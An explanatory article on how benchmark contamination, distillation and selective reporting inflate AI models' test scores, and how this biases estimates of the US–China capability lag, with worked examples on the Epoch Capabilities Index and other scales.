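# Benchmark inflation in distilled AI models and how to correct US–China lag estimates for it

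## What a capability lag is, and how a test score can overstate a model

A capability lag is the time between one group's AI models reaching a level of ability and another group's models reaching it. Most public argument about lags concerns American and Chinese developers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. Analysts estimate lags from test scores and release dates, so if the scores on one side overstate what the models can do, the estimate will be wrong too.

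In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). Estimates of its lag ranged from about two to eight months. The US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that, based on the scores DeepSeek had published, V4 Pro was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's own tests, some of them unpublished, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old (CAISI, 2026). In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek judged that on reasoning tests the model trailed the frontier, meaning the most capable publicly released models of the day, by roughly three to six months.

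### From scores and dates to months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs for the model to fix. The score, usually the percentage of tasks solved, depends on the test conditions as well as the model. DeepSeek measured V4 Pro at 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, while CAISI measured it at 74%. CAISI tentatively attributes the difference to its own prompts, surrounding software and limit on how much text the model may process.

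An analyst converts a trailing group's score into a lag by finding the leading group's first model that scored as high and counting the months between the two releases. *How far behind are open models*, by the team that runs WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, gives an example. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, passed certain score thresholds on several benchmarks. DeepSeek's R1 passed the same thresholds on its release on 20 January 2025, so the lag on those thresholds was 4.3 months.

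An overstated score distorts a lag estimate when the trailing model is matched to an earlier frontier model with the same score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading group's best model scored 60% in January, 70% in May and 80% in September, and that a rival releases a model in December that scores 80%. The lag looks like three months. If the December model would score only 70% on equally hard questions of the same kind that were new to it, it should be matched to the May model, and the lag is seven months. The ten extra points made the lag look four months shorter. Because older frontier models score lower, overstating the trailing model's score always biases the estimate towards too short a lag.

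Estimates of the lag matter to policymakers, AI companies and investors. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party jointly warned in November 2026 that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Chris McGuire, writing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), used a seven-month American lead as evidence that US export controls on advanced chips are working. DeepSeek gave its estimate of "3 to 6 months" in the document introducing its product. R1's release briefly sank US stock markets, and when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* described it as a threat to company valuations that depend on a technological edge. The article also reported that American policymakers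 and AI executives had until then taken comfort in estimates of six to 12 months.

Estimates of the capability lag vary, partly because they compare different groups of models on different skills. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its general index of ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 figure of six to seven months for cyber skills. A Stanford University report called the US–China gap "effectively closed", according to Newsday. The WeirdML team found that the gap between open and closed models was about four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to 10 on private ones, whose questions are unpublished. The choice of skills may explain some of that difference too, but the pattern is what one would expect if scores on familiar tests were too high.

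### How a score gets ahead of ability

Benchmark inflation is the amount by which an AI model's score on a known test exceeds what its ability on comparable unseen work would predict. Driving test results can be inflated in a similar way. Examiners in many towns use a handful of regular routes, and a learner who has driven those routes fifty times may pass with hardly a fault, then struggle at the first unfamiliar roundabout. The learner didn't cheat on the test and can drive a little, but the result is a poor guide to how they will drive elsewhere.

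The most direct cause is contamination, which means that test questions or their answers, word for word or rephrased, are in the model's training data. Developers train on much of the public internet, which includes many of the best-known benchmarks and discussion of their answers, so contamination can happen unintentionally. Keeping the tests out takes deliberate filtering, and the WeirdML team suspects that developers of open models do not always filter thoroughly.

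A developer can also train a model on tasks of the same form as the benchmark, without any actual test question leaking in. Part of what the model gains is ordinary skill that carries over to other work, and part is familiarity with the format, which does not carry over. This need not be deliberate. Tasks with answers that a computer can check are convenient for both training and benchmarks, so the two tend to resemble each other.

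Selective reporting can make a model look better than it is even when every published score is correct, because the developer chooses which benchmarks, settings and rivals to include. DeepSeek's table for V4 Pro does include unfavourable comparisons, and in 19 of its 22 rows at least one of the three American models listed has a higher score. Still, V4 Pro did worse on several tests that the table leaves out. CAISI fixed its own list of benchmarks before seeing any results, so it could not have picked them for their outcome, but a list fixed in advance can still happen to favour one side's strengths. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* remarked that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and pointed to a private company's index on which the US–China gap has stayed about constant while the gap CAISI measures has widened.

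Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. In its most common form today, a developer sends the teacher many prompts and uses the replies as training data. Distillation is routine. Google makes its small Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones, as Toner (2026) pointed out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, and DeepSeek built V4 by training a single student on more than ten of its own specialist models. The political quarrel arises because American companies object to competitors distilling their models without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

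### Distilled ability is real ability

Skills that a model gains through distillation are real, unlike score gains from contamination. A learner taught by an excellent instructor drives better in any town. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that a teacher model's replies reflect its abilities, so training on them raises the student's abilities, and a developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask. Anyone who runs the student afterwards, whether a bank or a hacker, can use those skills regardless of where they came from, so lag estimates should count them.

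The House committee's report finds that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. It does not connect this finding to an assessment cited in the chairmen's foreword. In that assessment, from September 2026, an American developer judged that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese firm, could build complete cyber exploits unaided at about the level of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. If the assessment is right, the ability is real, and the gap on that skill was about five months whether or not Zhipu had help from American models.

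A White House memo of 23 April 2026, quoted in Defense One's *China has 'deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns' to steal US AI models* (2026), said that distilled models do not match the original's full performance but "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". If a student model is less capable than its teacher, an accurate test will give it a lower score. The memo's claim that the weaker student appears equal on some benchmarks therefore describes either inflation or selective reporting. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied a day later that the memo's description had been true a few months before but no longer held consistently, citing the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.

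They may both be right, about different skills. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the benefits of distillation are "very jagged", with very large gains in some areas, especially where a developer has no full training process of its own. This makes inflation harder to spot, because an uneven model also produces surprising differences between tests. Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in one outside evaluator's comparison of front-end coding. But in a simulated attack on a corporate network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI. That difference doesn't show that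 the coding result is inflated, because building web pages and breaking into networks are different skills, and K3 may be better at one of them.

A gap between a model's scores on two tests is evidence of inflation only when the tests measure the same thing at the same difficulty. V4 Pro's two-month and eight-month lag estimates come from different sets of benchmarks, so the six-month difference between them reflects some mixture of inflated scores and ordinary differences in what the benchmarks cover.

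### The lag there would have been without distillation

A separate question, and an important one for policy, is how far behind Chinese developers would be today if they had never distilled American models. Anthropic argues that observers see rapid Chinese progress and wrongly conclude that chip restrictions have failed, when the progress depends "in significant part" on extracted capabilities. Anthropic may be right, but its claim is about how Chinese developers would have done without distillation, and it gives no reason to think that test scores overstate what their models can do.

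Nobody can currently measure this quantity. According to CNAS, doing so would require training the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders have neither the starting model nor its private training data, and the distilled data is scattered across the American services that produced it. Even with all of these, the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Indirect evidence does not help much. Chinese models come closer to American ones on software benchmarks than on abstract puzzles, but this could mean either that software skills are easier to distil or that Chinese developers put scarce resources into skills that make money.

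Experts therefore differ on how much distillation matters. Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Senate that distillation clearly helps Chinese companies but is unlikely to be the main reason they follow so closely. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) favours a tougher US response but concedes that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular laboratory.

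Removing inflation and removing distilled ability both lengthen the estimated lag, so the two corrections are easy to confuse. Removing inflation moves the estimate from three months to, say, seven, because the model really is that far behind. Removing distilled ability might move it to 12, but no model in use is 12 months behind. Someone deciding whether a Chinese model could find weaknesses in a power grid's software needs the seven-month estimate. The 12-month estimate, if anybody could calculate it, would be for someone asking what China's industry could do without American models to learn from.

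### Both sides' scores can be too high

None of the causes of inflation is unique to China. Western developers train on the same internet, choose which benchmark results to publish and distil other companies' models, sometimes Chinese ones. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American laboratory Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its Inkling model. Private tests can also leak to Western companies. The WeirdML team names two known leaks that favour closed models, which are mostly American. OpenAI had access to problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, and the ARC-AGI puzzles have had some exposure through the online services that companies use to run their models. Both leaks would raise the leading side's scores, making the lag look longer than it is.

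The error in a lag therefore depends on net inflation, which is the trailing model's inflation minus the leading model's. In the invented example above, the December model scored 80% but should have scored 70%. If the September model's 80% was also ten points too high, the two models still match and the lag is three months after all. If the September score was only four points too high, net inflation is six points and the lag is longer than three months. If it was 15 points too high, net inflation is negative, and the correction shortens the lag.

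There is some reason to expect net inflation to be positive even if both sides behave identically. A lag calculation always matches a newer model from the trailing group with an older one from the leading group. Between the two releases, the benchmark's questions have more time to spread online and into training data, and developers have more time to practise on similar tasks. This advantage comes from releasing later, so a trailing American company would have it too.

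## Estimating the lag from scores and release dates

Before correcting a lag for benchmark inflation, an analyst has to estimate the uncorrected lag, and estimates for a single model can differ widely. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up in frontier AI and that K3 had overturned the usual estimate of six to eight months, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), published the same month by an independent analyst, gives lags for K3 ranging from about five weeks to 11 months. The spread comes mostly from four choices: which scale to compare models on, which models to include, which dates to count from, and whether to look backward or forward.

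### Choosing a scale

An estimate of K3's lag from a single benchmark depends almost entirely on which benchmark the analyst picks. K3 had no lag on Code Arena, a front-end coding comparison in which people vote on web pages built by different models, because it won. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that K3 solved about 39% of the problems on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90%. The July analyst found that K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, which makes its lag on hard mathematics more than seven months. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks favoured K3's strengths. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, but 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work (tasks in which a model acts over many steps), and none tested cyber skills.

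Analysts therefore prefer scales that combine many benchmarks. One of the best known is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Version 4.0 combined ten tests of reasoning, coding, general knowledge and agentic work, according to Open Source For You's *Kimi K2.6 Pushes Open-Weights AI To Within Three Points Of Frontier Models*. Artificial Analysis sets each test's weight by hand. The July analyst objects that agentic and short coding tasks carry 58% of the weight, and that the index does not account for how hard each test is. In a plain weighted average, a rise from 90% to 95% on a test where most models score near the top counts as much as a rise from 5% to 10% on an equally weighted test that almost no model can do. The analyst still considers the index a good guide to everyday usefulness.

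Scores on the index also change when Artificial Analysis revises it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 54 on version 4.0. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) reports that by mid-June 2026 the best open-weight model on version 4.1 was Zhipu's GLM-5.2, with 51, so K2.6 must have scored below 51 on that version. A lag estimate should use scores from a single version.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by Epoch AI, replaces the hand-set weights with a statistical model. The idea comes from item response theory, a method for estimating the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. In its simplest form, described in Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory*, the chance that a person answers a question correctly depends only on the gap between the person's ability and the question's difficulty. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind applied this to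 whole benchmarks. The formula that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use for the score a model should get on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with an ability of 150 should score 50%, because C − D is zero. A model at 160 should score 73%, and one at 170 should score 88%. The slope depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep and scores rise quickly over a small range of ability. With a slope of 0.3, the model at 160 would already score 95%, leaving little room for the model at 170 to do better. A benchmark with both easy and hard tasks covers a wider range but has fewer tasks at each level, so its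 results are noisier, as *A benchmark is a sensor* explains.

Rearranging the formula gives ln(p/(1−p)) = a × (C − D), where p is the score. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, the logarithm of the odds of success. Log-odds rise in a straight line with ability, while percentage scores change more slowly near 0% and 100%. In the example, raising the score from 50% to 73% takes ten points of ability, and so does raising it from 73% to 88%.

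The abilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown, so a computer estimates them together. It starts with every ability and difficulty at zero and every slope at one, predicts the scores, and adjusts the numbers to minimize the squared errors plus a small penalty for extreme values. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method works with missing scores as long as the tests overlap. If models A and B took one benchmark and models B and C took another, A and C can be compared through B. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model an ECI.

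The scale has no natural zero, because adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. It found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to about 26 days.

ECI has weaknesses of its own. A single number cannot describe a model that is much better at some things than others. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better than the formula predicted on the software bugs of SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests models on images. Epoch also has to choose which benchmarks to include. It leaves out rankings based on people's votes because they don't produce a score between 0 and 1, so K3's win at building web pages doesn't raise its ECI. Scores also change whenever Epoch refits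 its statistical model to new data. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had an ECI of 156.6 in Epoch's data from May 2026 and 154.6 in September, a drop equal to about seven weeks of frontier progress.

### Choosing models and dates

Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, but the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is not the same as China's lag behind America. According to Epoch AI, the open-weight lag temporarily disappeared in the summer of 2024 because Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, an American model, matched the best closed model on ECI.

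The lag estimate also depends on which versions of a model the analyst includes. OpenAI sells Pro versions of its models, which use more computing power per answer. In Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026, K3 has an ECI of 157.3. With Pro versions included, K3 ranks between GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so the lag is 4.4 to 5.3 months. Without them, it ranks between the standard GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, and the lag is 2.8 to 4.4 months. Including Pro versions makes sense for measuring what the best American models can do at any price, and excluding them makes sense for comparing ordinary products.

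A release date can be ambiguous when a model is available online before its weights are published. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its online service on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The two dates are twelve days apart, which hardly matters for a seven-month lag but is about an eighth of a three-month lag.

The estimated lag depends on the day it is measured. When K3 was released, a higher-scoring American model had already been out for 4.4 months. On 1 September, K3 was still the best Chinese model in Epoch's table, and the lag had grown to 5.9 months. The lag grows by a day every day until the trailing group releases a better model, so averaging over all days gives a longer lag than averaging over release days.

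### Reading off the months

Threshold crossing, which gave the 4.3-month lag between o1-preview and R1, measures the time between two groups' first models to reach a chosen score. For K3, using Epoch's September scores, the lag depends on the threshold. GPT-5.2 Pro was the first American model above both 154 and 155, in December 2025. GPT-5.3 Codex was the first above 156 and GPT-5.4 Pro the first above 157. K3 was the first Chinese model above each of the four, so the lags are 7.1, 7.1, 5.3 and 4.4 months, an average of six months. The lower thresholds give longer lags because American models passed them earlier, while K3 passed all four at once. The best Chinese model before it, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, had an ECI of 153.6.

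Missing tests can also distort lag estimates based on threshold crossing. In a discussion of *How far behind are open models*, a reader calculated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro would be about five months behind at some thresholds of one benchmark and eight to nine months behind at others. The WeirdML team agreed, but said that some of these thresholds were judgement calls that depended on whether anyone had tested GLM 5.1, an earlier open model. If GLM 5.1 would have passed a threshold but nobody tested it, V4 Pro is counted as the first open model to pass, and the lag looks longer than it was.

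A second approach compares a trailing model with the frontier models that score just below and just above it. The model just below gives a lag that is too long, because the trailing model is better than it, and the model just above gives a lag that is too short. On ECI, K3's neighbours are GPT-5.3 Codex, 161 days older, and GPT-5.4 Pro, 133 days older, which gives the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The July analyst had to use a preliminary, unofficial ECI of 155.5, but this gave K3 the same neighbours and therefore the same range. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored between Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, released 49 and 37 days earlier. This gives a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months, which explains why people came to speak of a gap of weeks.

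Both of these methods are sensitive to when companies release models. To reduce this effect, an analyst can fit a line to each group's record-setting models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines, which is the time between the two groups reaching the same score. The July analyst got 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index, using S-shaped curves because that index cannot go above 100, and 6.1 months on ECI, using straight lines. But a fitted line can hide a sudden break in the trend. K3 is almost twice the size of V4, so it might have started a new trend for Chinese developers. The analyst doubts this because earlier breaks came from reasoning models and agents rather than from size. *On Kimi K3* adds that K3's preliminary ECI was exactly on the Chinese trend line.

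Epoch AI's published trend line for the frontier, which consists entirely of American models, allows a check with newer data. The line passed K3's score of 157.3 around 10 February 2026, 5.1 months before K3's release. But Epoch's 90% range for K3's ECI is 154.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to lags of 7.3 to 3.1 months on the same line. Uncertainty about K3's ability affects the lag estimate at least as much as the choice between nearest models and trend lines.

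### Looking backward and forward

The lags so far are backward-looking: they measure how long ago the frontier was where the trailing model is now. A forward-looking lag is a forecast of how long the trailing group will take to reach today's frontier. If the frontier is G points ahead and gains r points a year while the trailing group gains s points a year, the backward-looking lag is G/r years and the forward-looking lag is G/s years. The two are equal if both groups improve at the same steady rate. For example, if the frontier is six points ahead and gains 14 points a year, the backward-looking lag is about five months. If the trailing group gains ten points a year, the forward-looking lag is about seven months.

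The July analyst forecast when Chinese models would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Epoch had no ECI for it, so the analyst converted a score on Anthropic's version of the index and got 161. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with a 90% range of 8.7 to 14.4 months. That range excludes the uncertainty in Mythos Preview's score, which the analyst puts between 158 and 166. Moonshot's and Zhipu's individual trend lines reach 161 in late December 2026, 8.6 and 8.8 months after the announcement.

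The analyst counted those 11 months from Anthropic's announcement. The wait from K3's release in July is just under eight months, which is the better figure to compare with K3's backward-looking lag.

The table gives K3's lag in months under each method. The first two columns of figures come from the July analyst, and the last uses Epoch's September scores.

| Method | Artificial Analysis index | ECI, July | ECI, September |
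|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold crossing (154 to 157) | – | – | 4.4–7.1 |
| Nearest frontier models | 1.2–1.6 | 4.4–5.3 | 4.4–5.3 |
| Trend lines | 2.9 | 6.1 | 5.1 (K3 against the frontier line) |
| Forward-looking, to Mythos Preview | – | 11 | – |

Epoch's September table lists three other recent Chinese flagships, all further behind at release than K3 was. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, released in August, has an ECI of 156.4 and was 4.9 to 5.8 months behind by the nearest-model method. DeepSeek's August update of V4 Pro, at 155.2, was 6.2 to 8.0 months behind, and GLM-5.2, at 152.0, was 6.9 to 8.3 months behind.

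### The published estimates

Epoch AI estimates from ECI scores that the US–China lag averaged seven months since 2023. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last time the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4. The data run to December 2025, so the average excludes K3.

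That one-point allowance can shorten a lag by months. V4 Pro has an ECI of 149.2 in the September table. GPT-5 was the first model to pass that score, at 150.0, and V4 Pro came out 8.5 months later. But GPT-5 is within a point of V4 Pro, so under Epoch's rule the American lead begins with GPT-5 Pro, which scored 150.3 and came out two months after GPT-5. The lag falls to 6.5 months because of a difference in ability that is too small to measure.

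In October 2025, Epoch AI published an average lag of three months for open-weight models behind closed ones. Its figure for January to May 2026 was four months. This is weak evidence that the lag grew. The first figure was 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For the second, Epoch AI used a generous test of whether an open model had caught up with a closed one. It resampled the benchmark scores at random to produce many versions of the index, and the open model had to score higher in only 5% of them. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's main estimate to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six. The average gap in the same period was eight points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's usual pace.

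Lags on the Artificial Analysis index are shorter. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches each record-setting open-weight model to the earliest closed model that scored at least as high. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024, fell to 2.2 months with V4 Pro in April 2026, and was 3.4 months with GLM-5.2 in June. The same rule applied to Epoch's ECI scores gives 8.5 months for V4 Pro and 6.9 for GLM-5.2. The models and dates are also the same, so the whole difference comes from the scale. For these models, the choice of scale matters much more than the choice between thresholds, neighbours and trend lines.

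The most recent figure is also fairly low. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis data to measure how many days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, Raschka put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, 177 days behind. Willison noted that K3.1 Pro had scored 55 on the index in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Raschka's three months and Epoch's average of seven come from different scales, so the difference between them doesn't show that the lag has halved.

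*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras and concludes that the time open models take to catch up halves with each era. For each era, the team chose benchmarks that suited the models of the time, set the best result on each benchmark at 100, and averaged the scores with equal weights. In the reasoning era, open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

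Three eras are weak evidence for a trend, and the team chose the benchmarks partly by taste. They also measured how long open models took to match the first leading model of each era, not the latest one. OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the agentic era, so they would typically have released two or three more by the time K2.6 caught up with Opus 4.5. Open models can therefore match each breakthrough sooner without getting closer to the current frontier.

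### Models that laboratories hold back

A developer may have a model long before its release date. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement, though the July analyst cautions that this may have been an earlier version. The public frontier reached a similar ECI on 23 April, with GPT-5.5 Pro. If a Chinese model reaches an ECI of 161, its lag will be about two months shorter when measured from public releases than when measured from the day Anthropic's staff first had a model of that ability.

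If American and Chinese developers both hold their models back for three months, the delays cancel out, so only the difference between their delays affects the lag estimate. The July analyst believes that American laboratories test more thoroughly for safety and that this could add a month to the true lag. Cloutier and colleagues accept that such testing may make catch-up times in the agentic era look shorter, but note that long delays are not new. They calculate that even if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, the wait until the release of Fable 5 was 114 days, about half of GPT-4's delay. Outsiders rarely know when either side finished a model, so nearly every published estimate uses release dates. Release dates show when a customer or an attacker could have used a model, but they understate the American lead if American companies have stronger models in-house.

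### Inflated scores go straight into the lag

None of these methods corrects for benchmark inflation. Comparing trend lines is no safer than matching single models, because if Chinese models' scores have been too high for years, the whole Chinese trend line is too high.

ECI offers some protection when only one score is inflated, because the model's other results pull its estimated ability back down. Epoch AI also runs many of the tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which makes it harder for developers to publish only flattering scores. But an independent test does not help if the questions were in the model's training data. The ECI formula has no term for inflation, so a model with inflated scores on most of its benchmarks gets a higher ability estimate. Epoch says there is some evidence that open-weight developers optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than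 closed ones, and that its estimates of the gap between them may therefore be too small.

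## How distillation and contamination raise scores

Some causes of benchmark inflation distort lag estimates more than others. Each should also produce a different pattern of results on other tests, which an analyst can use to tell the causes apart.

### Test questions in the training data

When a web page with benchmark questions ends up in a model's training data, the model can recall the answers at test time without working them out. American developers have found such questions in their own training data. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) cites Meta's finding that more than 10% of the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, were highly contaminated for Llama 2. It also cites OpenAI's finding that a quarter of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, had leaked into GPT-4's training data.

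Developers usually look for leaked questions by searching the training data for matching text. For GPT-3, OpenAI counted 13 shared words in a row as a match. A reworded question passes such a filter. Yang and colleagues had a language model reword benchmark questions until a matching filter no longer flagged them, then trained small models on the reworded versions. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 went from 29% to 95% on GSM-8K, a set of school maths problems, and the seven-billion version went from 45% to 88% on MMLU. CodeLlama, a programming model, rose from 36% to 81% on HumanEval, where GPT-4 scored 67%. Training on MMLU questions in Chinese also raised the larger Llama model's MMLU score, from 55% to at least 81%.

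Accidental leaks probably produce much smaller gains. In the MMLU experiment, the models went through the reworded questions 16 times, whereas a real training set might contain a given question once or twice among trillions of words. But a filter that searches for ten matching words in a row caught none of the reworded or translated MMLU questions. A slower method, which finds the most similar training texts and asks GPT-4 whether each one is the same question, caught nearly all of them. When Yang and colleagues ran it on samples of three large public training sets, they found reworded versions of 9% to 19% of HumanEval's problems.

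### A teacher that has seen the test

A student model can learn a test's contents even if its developer never uses the benchmark. If the teacher's training data included test questions, the practice problems and solutions it writes for the student may closely resemble them. Yang and colleagues found a likely case in CodeAlpaca, a public collection of 20,000 exercises that an OpenAI model wrote. It contained reworded versions of 21 HumanEval problems, 13% of the benchmark. Some of this overlap may be coincidence. One of the matching exercises asks for a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n, which has been a common exercise in beginners' textbooks for decades.

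A teacher can also pass on test knowledge through material that doesn't contain the test. In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) trained a tiny language model, a two-layer version of Google's BERT, on the GPQA Diamond questions until it scored 95%. They then trained a second tiny model to imitate it on a different set of questions, from medical exams. The second model scored 74% on GPQA without having seen a GPQA question, close to the 77% scored by OpenAI's o1, a leading model of the time. Without the contaminated teacher, it would have scored about 26%, roughly what guessing gives. A Llama student with three billion parameters inherited less, reaching only 39% although its teacher scored 100%.

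The student in that experiment copied the probabilities that its teacher gave to each possible answer, which carry much more information than the answer alone. Companies that distil a rival's closed model usually see only text. In a follow-up, *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested whether text alone can raise a student's score. They trained teachers on GPQA, had them write either sequences of numbers or answers to everyday instructions, and trained students on that output. The students' average GPQA score rose by 3.2 points with the number sequences and by 4.8 points with the everyday answers.

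Part of that gain did not come from contamination. When the researchers repeated the experiment for one student with a teacher that had not trained on GPQA, the number sequences still raised the student's score by 2.0 points, compared with 3.5 points with the contaminated teacher. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the difference is three questions. With the everyday answers, the difference was ten questions, which is more convincing but still small. The contaminated teacher's advantage was larger on ARC-Challenge, a school science benchmark, at nearly nine points. But that teacher had trained on the benchmark's practice questions, not its test questions, so it passed on skill at that kind of question.

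Transfer through unrelated text is unlikely to matter much when a Chinese developer copies Claude. Every student in the 2026 experiment belonged to the same model family as its teacher, and earlier work that the researchers cite found that transfer through number sequences requires a shared base model. Such transfer is more plausible when a developer distils its own models, as DeepSeek did with the specialists behind V4 and Google does with Gemini Flash, because the developer has the teacher's full probabilities and can start both models from the same base. If one specialist has seen a test, the student could score too high on it even though a search of the student's training data would find no test questions. The two models do not always need a shared design when the student copies the teacher's output scores directly. In *Training on the Test Model* (2024), which studied models that rank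 search results, some students of contaminated teachers beat a standard model by more than ten points on a measure of search quality, despite having a different design from their teachers.

### Practising on the right kind of task

A developer can raise a benchmark score without any leaked test questions by training the model on the teacher's answers to prompts that resemble the test. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested the belief, common at the time, that a small open model could nearly match ChatGPT after training on its answers. The researchers trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens (word fragments) of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had posted online.

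In a blind comparison, crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. On MMLU, HumanEval and Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the imitators did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. They had learned ChatGPT's style, increasingly using lists where ChatGPT did, and the share of their answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. The crowd workers, who were not experts, often missed the factual errors.

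The researchers then took ten questions and answers from Natural Questions, asked ChatGPT to write 6,000 more like them, and trained the models on those. The 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 20 to 27, against 31 for ChatGPT, and the seven-billion model's rose from 17 to 22. Training on the much larger set of general conversations had instead lowered their scores to 15 and 10. Some of the gain may come from format, because the marking required an exact match and the 6,000 examples had short answers, unlike the conversations.

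This experiment is dated, because its models were small and mostly imitated finished answers, whereas developers now also distil the long worked reasoning of stronger models. Gudibande and colleagues thought that matching ChatGPT broadly would take far larger and more varied collections of its outputs, and a developer that gathers millions of exchanges may have such a collection.

Reinforcement learning can have the same narrowing effect without a teacher. The model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training strengthens whatever led to success. To raise a SWE-bench score, a developer can build thousands of tasks in the same form, each with a real code repository, a bug description and hidden tests. Western and Chinese developers both train this way, and the question is how much of the skill carries over to other kinds of work.

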